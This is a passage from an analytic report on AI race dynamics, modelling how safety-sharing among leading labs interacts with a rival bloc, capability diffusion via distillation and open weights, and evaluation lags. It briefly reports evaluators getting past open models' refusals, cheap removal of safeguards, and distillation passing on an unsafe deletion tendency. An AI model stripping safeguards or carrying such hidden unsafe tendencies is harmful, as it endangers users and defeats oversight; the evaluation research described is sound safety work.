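For two contestants, this is 0.5% + 0.6κ. Two blocs would race as hard as three laboratories, which face 8.3%, if κ were about 0.129, or about 1.7 times Gan's 0.075. This calculation isn't in Gan's paper. At that κ, a year's head start would multiply a bloc's odds of winning by 4.7 instead of 2.5. For two blocs to race as hard as four laboratories, κ would have to be about 2.3 times Gan's value.

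A bigger prize would not be enough, because with the original κ the hurdle for two contestants would reach only 8.0% even if Π were enormous. The calculation also uses the same B for a bloc as for a single company. A bloc of several companies would have more to lose, so κ would probably have to rise further.

Nobody knows whether κ would rise or fall. It would rise if an early lead gave one bloc a military advantage that the other could never overcome. But being first would matter less, and κ would fall, if Chinese customers kept buying Chinese models and American customers kept buying American ones regardless of which bloc got there first.

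### Enmity between teams

Blocs may also dislike each other more than companies do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of an AI race between teams that may dislike each other. Each team gives up some of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the more it gave up for safety, the less likely a disaster is. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. It ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

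Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat and get (1 − e)s, where e measures its hostility to the leader. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and get almost s − Δ. It will cut whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore limit its safety level to Δ/e, unless its lead is greater than e, in which case it can choose full safety. The limit is lower when the lead is smaller or the runner-up is more hostile.

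The next table gives the average risk of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams | 61% | 80% |
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |

Going from four teams to two lowers the risk by 19 percentage points if enmity between them stays the same. If the change also turns moderate rivals into bitter ones, the risk rises from 61% to 67%. The two effects cancel out when enmity rises to about 0.86. These numbers are illustrative and assume that a bloc acts as one team no more capable than a single company, but they show that the risk depends on how hostile the teams are as well as how many there are.

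Members of a group who test one another's models may also learn how close their rivals are. Roussel and colleagues note that in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model, knowing too much about a rival's progress increases the danger, because a leader who learns that the runner-up is close behind has to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden progress makes it harder for companies to hold back together. The results probably differ mainly because companies in the 2016 model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that stops holding back. Real developers can respond, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's model a better guide to an agreement that lasts for years.

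### Allies who will have to fight each other later

Even a group that wanted to beat D might not be good at it. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, study three contestants, two of whom can ally against the third. If the alliance wins, the partners fight each other for the prize. They can't sign a binding contract about how hard each will try.

Among three contestants, no two ever both want such an alliance, and the one left out always gains. If all three are equally strong, each has a one-third chance of winning without an alliance. If two of them ally, the outsider's chance rises to 54%, according to the paper's formulas. Each ally cuts its effort by more than half, because it would have to fight again for anything it won and because it hopes its partner will do the work. The outsider tries only about 6% harder, so total effort falls by about a third.

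If effort here means speed at the expense of testing, such an alliance would make the race safer overall, even though some competition would shift to those outside it. But it would also leave its members worse off, which is a reason to doubt that it would form. In related models, alliances benefit their members when no one can choose how hard to try, or when the partners agree in advance how to divide the winnings. A government could enforce such an agreement among its own companies more easily than the companies could themselves. A safety-sharing agreement does not divide profits, so its members have little reason to compete as a group.

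Companies can also group together to reduce their costs. *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch, 1995) models firms that first form associations, such as joint research ventures or groups with a common standard, and then compete in the same market. The resulting associations are unequal in size and inefficient. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) adds that if any firm may join and all firms are alike, they form one big association, but firms that benefit unequally may not.

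One of Belleflamme's examples looks a lot like A, B, C and D. There are four firms, and each extra member of an association lowers a firm's costs by 1, 3, 5 or 6, depending on the firm. The three that benefit most form an association, and the fourth stays out although it is free to join. Joining would lower its own costs by 3 and its rivals' costs by a total of 14. A firm's own saving counts four times in the profit formula here, and its rivals' savings count once against it. The firm is better off alone because 12 is less than 14.

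A developer might refuse to join a safety exchange if its rivals would gain more from its membership than it would. But it also benefits when rivals become safer, because they are less likely to cause a disaster that ruins everyone, whereas rivals with lower costs only hurt it. Developers should therefore be more willing to share safety knowledge than ways of cutting costs. This difference disappears when the same finding improves safety and also gives rivals a commercial advantage, as it might if a method for making agents more obedient also made them more useful.

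Belleflamme also describes a real case in which nine computer companies split into two rival alliances in 1988, each backing its own version of the Unix operating system. Axelrod and colleagues could largely explain who joined which alliance by assuming that companies prefer a large alliance but avoid their closest rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperated in 2026 even though they are among each other's closest rivals. That suggests they had a reason other than winning a standards war, most obviously fear of a common disaster. Their plan for a joint standards authority could still lead to a similar contest if companies outside it backed a standard of their own.

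### Which came first, the agreements or the rivalry

The competition between America and China is older than the agreements. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, so it can't have caused the rivalry.

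The founding dates of the Western groups also don't suggest that any of them formed to oppose another. But the dates can't rule out a smaller effect, in which an agreement makes an existing rivalry worse. It is too early to look for that in groups that are only months old.

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how a race among companies might become a race among states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players sometimes raced as companies, sometimes as state-backed companies, and sometimes directly as states. A race involving only companies tended to emerge when governments left them alone and ignored the risks. The games could become more competitive when China was heavily involved.

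In some of these games, poor safety at one country's leading companies gave another state a reason to attack them physically. This happened more often with China as the attacker, when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. An agreement that made American developers visibly safer might therefore reassure a rival state instead of provoking it. However, the players were acting out roles and did not have to live with the consequences of ordering a missile strike.

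None of the models described here combines a safety-sharing group, a rival bloc and the spread of knowledge between them, so a combined answer has to draw on several models. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) comes fairly close. It observes that development teams deal more with their own group than with outsiders, and examines how such networks affect decisions about safety.

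### How much displacement would cancel the gain

In the running example, the total hazard after the members have sped up is 0.79, 0.21 less than without the agreement. D would cancel the whole reduction if its hazard rose by 0.21, from 0.40 to 0.61.

| | A | B | C | D | Total H | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 63.2% |
| Members share and lose 30% of the gain | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 54.6% |
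| D's hazard also rises by a fifth | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 58.1% |
| D's hazard also rises by about half | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 63.2% |

If D is already racing, a 50% increase is large. In Gan's model, going to full speed would raise D's cumulative hazard by only about a fifth (third row), so the agreement would still have done some good.

The less an outsider is racing now, the more damage provoking it could do. Gan's figures for two and three laboratories imply that going from 11% research to 50% raises cumulative hazard by a little over 80%. If D did that, its hazard would be about 0.73, and the probability of an accident would be roughly 67%, which is worse than with no agreement. So it matters whether Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence.

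The number of outsiders also matters. If there were three developers like D instead of one, each would have to raise its hazard only from 0.40 to 0.47 to cancel the members' gain. Even developers that were already racing could manage that increase of less than a fifth.

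## How capabilities cross group boundaries, and how fast

D's hazard can also change through diffusion, when D learns about a repair or a training method from A, B or C. Much of this knowledge would reach D without any agreement, so how much knowledge an agreement adds or holds back depends on how fast it already spreads.

### Six routes across the boundary

A research paper mostly spreads methods. A competitor who reads how to train a better model still needs the chips, data and engineers to do it. The author can slow the spread by publishing late or not at all, but can't take back a published paper. Stanford's Alpaca model was an early public demonstration of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* names it as one of the first examples to show that the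 method worked. Safety methods spread through publication too. Any developer could use the testing materials that Anthropic released after its exchange with OpenAI.

An open-weight release gives away a finished model. Other companies can download it the same day and adapt it, although they don't necessarily learn how its developer trained it. Nobody can recall the copies after a release, but the developer decides beforehand how much to give away. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but not those of GPT-5, which came out two days later and which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates as much stronger. American companies, as well as Chinese ones, gain capabilities from open-weight releases. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight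 one.

Distillation lets a competitor copy part of a finished model's capability without obtaining the model. The competitor sends the model a very large number of questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model on them. This can start on the day the model goes on sale. The owner can limit the copying by closing suspicious accounts, but copying can be hard to distinguish from heavy use by a legitimate customer.

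Employees who change jobs take know-how with them, including which experiments failed. Companies seldom publish their failures. The new employer can use this knowledge almost immediately, whether it concerns safety or capability. Confidentiality agreements slow this down a little. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

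Shared suppliers can spread knowledge quickly. Irregular, which supplied the faulty test environments of 2026, warned its customers within days of hearing from Anthropic. A tester could also pass details of one customer's unreleased model to another customer, though customers can try to prevent this in their contracts.

Theft can transfer everything at once, including models that the developer hasn't released. Better security slows a thief, but the developer may never notice the loss. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange covers threats of unauthorised access, so sharing safety knowledge could help to close this route.

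### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Edwards and Emberson (2026), also at Epoch AI, measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

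The test is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher than the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a lag of more than four months, since it is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

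Particular abilities may matter more for accident risk than an average, and hacking is an obvious one after the break-ins of 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 separate hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it may slightly underestimate them.

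Those comparisons include closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI wouldn't predict whether open models would match them soon. Some early evidence came later in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the newest American models. It completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models. On 41 real browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the American models did so for 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary and used only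 a few tests, but it suggests that the estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag was already out of date for the most advanced hacking.

### American and Chinese models

CAISI also tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, on nine benchmarks in five fields, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% in one mathematics contest, but on a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

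But CAISI is an agency of one of the competing governments, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. In CAISI's data, the gap between the countries is widening, while in an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis it is roughly constant. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four.

More recent reports point in opposite directions. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Both could be right, because a small percentage difference can represent a lot of time.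 For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only 5% apart on Epoch's index.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open models behind best closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, hacking only, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, American government tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, DeepSeek's tests | 2 months |
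| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese models behind competitors, forecast of November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The six estimates measure different things, and they aren't independent because many Chinese models are also open-weight. But in all six, a lead in finished capability lasts months rather than years.

### Matching a model and building the next one

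A lag of four months on benchmarks doesn't mean that a follower could build the leader's next model four months after the leader.

A benchmark score can exaggerate what a follower's model can do, because developers know the public benchmarks in advance and can train for them. *How far behind are open models* estimates that these benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although some private tests may overstate it by running the open models through hosting companies that degrade their performance. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Distillation is one possible reason. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do well on common tasks and worse on unusual ones, and expresses a strong suspicion that Zhipu distilled GLM-5.2 from Claude Opus. The Decoder's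 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Without the companies' training data, these explanations remain plausible guesses.

Even when a follower's model fully deserves its score, matching an existing model may be easier than building the first one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh of the computing power to train, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Some of the difference may be due to good engineering at Moonshot, but a follower can also skip approaches that failed elsewhere, and it knows that the goal is achievable. These advantages are much smaller when it tries to build a model that nobody has built yet.

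Suppose D trains its models on A's answers and stays four months behind. If A stopped releasing models, D might match A's last one and then stall, or keep improving and overtake A. Before A stopped, D's benchmark scores could be the same in both cases.

The leaders may also be further ahead in research than in products. Edwards and Emberson point out that closed developers don't always release their most capable models. These developers can still use the unreleased models to help develop the next ones. Chinese developers have said that their own models speed up their research too, so they probably do more than copy others' work. Chips are a separate obstacle, because a company can understand a training method and still lack the computers to use it.

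All of this affects who wins a race, but the chance of an accident depends more on whether a developer has a powerful model than on whether it could have invented one. D could lose control of an agent it had copied as easily as one it had designed.

### Whether safeguards travel with capability

Developers build some safeguards into a model by training it to refuse harmful requests. They keep others outside the model, such as monitoring, filters and the ability to ban users or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads or steals a model gets only the built-in safeguards, and AISI warns that people who have the model's parameters can often undo these easily. A model distilled from another learns to refuse harmful requests only if its own developer trains it to.

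Recent tests suggest that the safeguards in leading open-weight models are weak. In AISI's hacking tests, they barely interfered. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past the refusals without much difficulty. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests either. These tests don't directly compare the safeguards of open and closed models, because the testers had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which ordinary customers can't do.

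Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a more direct comparison by Yong and colleagues (2026). Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests about weapons of mass destruction than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers could remove its safeguards cheaply with almost no loss of capability.

Refusals are mainly a defence against misuse. Accidents are more likely to come from a model's own unsafe tendencies, which distillation can pass on. Nexairi Mentis also summarises an experiment by Dang and colleagues (2026) in which a model learned from one that tended to delete things unsafely. The new model's deletion rate was 100%, against a baseline of 5%, even though the training data had been filtered for suspicious keywords. This account is second-hand, and an experiment built around one tendency can't show how often distillation passes on such tendencies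 by chance. But if D did copy a hidden flaw from A, A's later repair to its own model wouldn't fix D's.

Open-weight models have a safety advantage because outside researchers can examine their parameters. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. To do the same work on a closed model, researchers would need the developer to grant special access.

### Safety sharing as protection against copying

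Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's capabilities on an industrial scale. Anthropic, which considers itself the victim, said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but said these companies had broken its terms of service and its rules on which regions could use Claude. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

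Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information that would help them detect such copying. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Forum's public description of the exchange doesn't mention distillation, but the "threats" category could include it.

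There is a reasonable safety argument for sharing warnings about copying. If a copier takes the capability without the safeguards, catching it early keeps a powerful and poorly protected model off the market for longer. But American authorities also estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars in revenue a year, according to The Decoder. A warning about a fraudulent account therefore protects both the public and the members' commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which the members care about more. The companies' terms of service forbid the copying however good the copier's safeguards are.

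An agreement that blocks distillation reduces the spread of capabilities, whatever its members' motives, but it is doubtful that this has happened yet. In July 2026, months after Anthropic's accusation and Bloomberg's report, AISI found that the hacking gap was narrower than in 2025. However, Zhipu may have gathered its training data before the defences improved, and Ahmed forecasts a nine-month lag on the assumption that the defences will have more effect in future. Blocking distillation also does nothing about models that companies release openly.

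### Pax Silica

Governments have begun to guard the same boundary. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including chips, minerals and energy. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

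Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints a declaration whose signatories agree to protect critical infrastructure and "sensitive technologies", which include software and knowledge as well as goods. A technology is sensitive if acquiring it, by theft or otherwise, would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The declaration mainly addresses theft and illicit transfer. It sets no rules for open-weight releases or scientific papers, and it doesn't mention AI accidents.

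The text doesn't name China, but *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry objected the next day to "exclusive groupings" in AI. On the day of the signing, the American Commerce Department released a more concrete measure, a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule could slow Chinese developers even if they learned every American training method, because it limits what they can do with that knowledge.

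In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon grew from 29 members to 37, including Russia and Brazil. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion article, compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but also gives good reasons to doubt the comparison. Pax Silica is non-binding, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Within days of signing the declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance.

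Talks like these could carry safety knowledge across the boundary that the declaration is supposed to protect. A fix for a dangerous flaw would rarely give anyone a military advantage, so sharing it should usually be compatible with the declaration. But the declaration makes no explicit exception for safety findings, and an official deciding whether a company could warn a Chinese developer about a flaw would find little guidance in it.

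## How diffusion changes the total risk

Safety knowledge and capability can reach D together, though rarely in equal amounts. A list of jailbreaks is mostly safety knowledge. Stolen model parameters can give D much more capability without helping D control it.

In the running example, the total hazard was 0.79 after A, B and C shared their findings and lost 30% of the gain by speeding up. D accounted for 0.40 of that total. The members' repairs halve a developer's hazard at any given speed, so if D gets half of that reduction, its hazard falls by a quarter, to 0.30. If D also learns enough to build stronger models, its hazard then rises, by half in this example.

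| Safety diffusion | Capability diffusion | What D learns | D's hazard | Total H | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Almost nothing | 0.40 | 0.79 | 54.6% |
| High | Low | Repairs and tests | 0.30 | 0.69 | 49.8% |
| Low | High | How to build stronger models | 0.60 | 0.99 | 62.8% |
| High | High | Both | 0.45 | 0.84 | 56.8% |

In the third row, the probability is almost back to the 63.2% it was without any agreement. That case is plausible, because AI companies sell access to their models and some publish the parameters, while many incident reports stay private. But most of that capability would spread without the agreement. A confidential exchange probably spreads little additional capability or safety knowledge, which leaves D in the first row.

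With these invented numbers, D is slightly more dangerous when it learns everything than when it learns nothing. The table also assumes that the members' behaviour doesn't change. In reality, A may test less when D is close behind, or race less when it can't keep a lead.

### When one method improves both

Training on human feedback is hard to place in the table because developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests and follow instructions, but it also makes the models much more useful. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than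 a hundred times larger.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give this method as an example of safety research that also improves performance. They distinguish two worries a government might have about sharing such research, that it could improve the world's best models and that it could help a rival catch up. If A and D invent a method together, both of their models improve and the gap between them may stay the same. If A teaches D a method that A has used for years, the best models get no better, but D gets closer to them. Joint invention could add accident risk at every developer that uses the method, while teaching D an existing method adds risk mainly at D and shortens A's lead.

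Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment, so even a method that adds no ability can make a model easier to sell. Suppose a method makes D's agents 25% less likely to cause an accident on each task, and customers respond by giving them 50% more tasks. D's hazard is then 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times what it was, as the fourth row of the table shows. This case is hard because the method that makes D's agents safer also makes them more useful. Someone deciding whether to share it has to estimate both the drop in risk per task and the rise in the number of tasks, which depends on customers as well as on D.

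### What a shorter lead does to caution

If A is eight months ahead of D, it can spend up to eight months testing a model and still release first. If diffusion cuts the lead to four months, A has only four months for testing. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race very close around the arrival of advanced AI. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance. Bostrom is more positive about openness on safety methods and developers' goals, and expects openness to have mostly good short-term effects.

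How much this matters depends on how a head start affects the chance of winning. In Gan's model, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, and four more months of testing would lower it to 48%. With only a four-month lead, its chance would fall from 40% to 33%. The drop is about seven percentage points in both cases, so the length of the lead hardly changes the effect of the delay. But if the first to arrive takes everything, a laboratory with a year's lead could test for four more months and still win, while one with a three-month lead would lose the whole prize. Bostrom's warning is most convincing when the race is winner-takes-all.

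D may also behave differently once it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people who were losing took more unsafe options, which suggests that D might become more careful. Stafford and colleagues find that catching up lowers the shared risk only if the two sides are bitter enemies and the laggard is capable enough to gamble on winning. It raises the risk if they are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard has little hope of winning even by cutting corners.

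Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level probably won't cheat if a judge might catch them, and those far behind give up. A runner who is a little behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. In the model, both sides would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If that holds for AI, a leak to a capable and bitterly hostile rival could create less accident risk than a leak to an ordinary commercial competitor. That conclusion is surprising, and it comes from a model with only two players and three levels of knowledge. The model also does not cover what a hostile rival might do with the technology on purpose.

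Capability diffusion can also increase the number of developers able to cause a serious accident. *Racing to Ruin* suggests a version of its model in which a second firm near the frontier contributes almost as much risk as the leader. In another version, existing models stay dangerous even after firms stop improving them. Raising that danger by the same amount at every level of technology makes the race last longer, because firms that already expect to be ruined have less to protect. Firms have more reason to stop when the danger grows as they advance. An open-weight release might instead add a danger that stays the same however far they advance. A can't remove the danger of D's copies by pausing its own research, so it may see less point in pausing.

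### If every laboratory published everything

A head start is also worth less when rivals can copy it. Gan takes this to its limit by supposing that every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. The laboratories then work from one shared frontier, whose speed depends on their average research share, z. Each laboratory's payoff is

U = e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N).

The first factor is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the second is the discount for waiting until month T. The third is what the laboratory can expect to own at the end, which is its own value B plus an equal chance of the prize Π.

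A laboratory can't improve its odds by doing more research, because everyone arrives together. Its extra research raises z by only 1/N of the amount, but this scales the added danger and the time saved equally. The 1/N cancels out, so the laboratory weighs all of the added danger against all of the time saved. It stops adding research where V = r, the same condition as under a common rule on speed. This is Gan's Proposition 3.

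| | Research share | Length of the takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Complete and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the middle row, no laboratory gains by being first, but each still counts only a third of the danger it adds. Publication removes both the advantage of being first and this undercounting. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same condition lowers it to about 4%.

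In the model, publishing capability research slows it down because no laboratory will accept extra danger for a lead it can't keep. But this result requires every laboratory to publish everything. It also assumes that the laboratories have equal odds of the prize whatever they contribute, and that delay makes development safer. The model includes only the laboratories' own losses, so even this slow pace may be faster than is best for the public.

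Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **They come late.** The publisher keeps a head start until the release. If open models trail closed ones by four months, that could raise its chance of the prize from 33% to 40% in Gan's model.
- **They are incomplete.** A laboratory that keeps some research private can still gain by hurrying that part.
- **Foreign rivals can read them.** If D reads everything that A, B and C publish but publishes nothing itself, it has their knowledge plus its own.

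Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which is a large omission for a question about blocs. A, B and C might stop racing one another but still have to race D, a foreign rival.

These limits also explain how Gan and Bostrom can both be right. Complete openness ends the race because there is no lead to win. Partial openness may only shorten the lead while leaving the prize in place, so the leader has less time for testing and almost as much reason to hurry. Partial openness could therefore be riskier than secrecy, even if complete openness would be safer than both. Gan doesn't calculate how much openness it would take for the risk to start falling.

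Publishing only safety findings would not end the race in this way, because each laboratory could still gain a lead in capability.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

A report about a flaw in an unreleased model can also give away how good the model is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine how this kind of information changes a race between two states. Each state starts with some capability, x, and gives up part of it for safety, s, which leaves a performance of k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

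p = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The winner then uses the technology, and the probability of a disaster is 1 − s. The "decisiveness" of the race is m. If m is 0, luck alone decides the winner. If m is 6, a performance lead equal to a tenth of what a state gives up for full safety gives it about a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher performance always wins.

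Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each knows only its own. The risk is never higher in the first than in the second, because states that can't tell whether they are ahead or behind are reluctant to sacrifice safety. In the third, both capabilities are public, so the states compete less if they are far apart in capability but cut safety to get ahead if they are close.

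The value of m determines which of these effects is larger. In an example with very hostile states, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing a rival's capability could increase the danger. That model assumes that the best performer always wins, so this result applies to very decisive races and may not apply to others.

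Decisiveness can change as a technology develops. Early in the work on the atomic bomb, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a rise in decisiveness. If AI follows the same course, telling rivals about one another's capabilities would be safer early on than near the end, when developers know exactly what work remains.

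Two Cold War cases from 1957 illustrate the effects. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, hoping to discourage the Americans. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik accurately showed the Americans that a rival was slightly ahead in space, and they launched their own satellite within four months. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and a missile build-up is only loosely comparable to cutting corners on safety.

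The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which doesn't fit AI very well because several developers run dangerous systems at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add a version in which the loser's safety matters too. Both states then spend less on safety, because each one's precautions protect it from only part of the danger. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and the states are very hostile (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), the paper's formula for the first situation implies that safety falls by up to 45%. Capability diffusion could similarly make A less careful by making D's accidents as dangerous as A's.

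### Sharing knowledge so that a laggard stops

So far D has learned things without giving anything in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines a bargain in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons.

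In the model, two states do AI research. Their discoveries bring immediate benefits and will eventually produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a large and lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both states go back to racing.

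The leader can then be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing supply of useful technology without paying for research. Both face less accident risk because only the leader is trying out new technology.

Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is too safe to bother sharing. Higher stakes can help the two reach a bargain. If losing were less harmful in this example, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would no longer offer it.

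The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the laggard would then fall further behind, until it was no longer a threat and the leader could safely stop paying. Some laggards would foresee this and refuse from the beginning. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

An agreement is still possible when one side could cheat without the other seeing it, though in fewer circumstances. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

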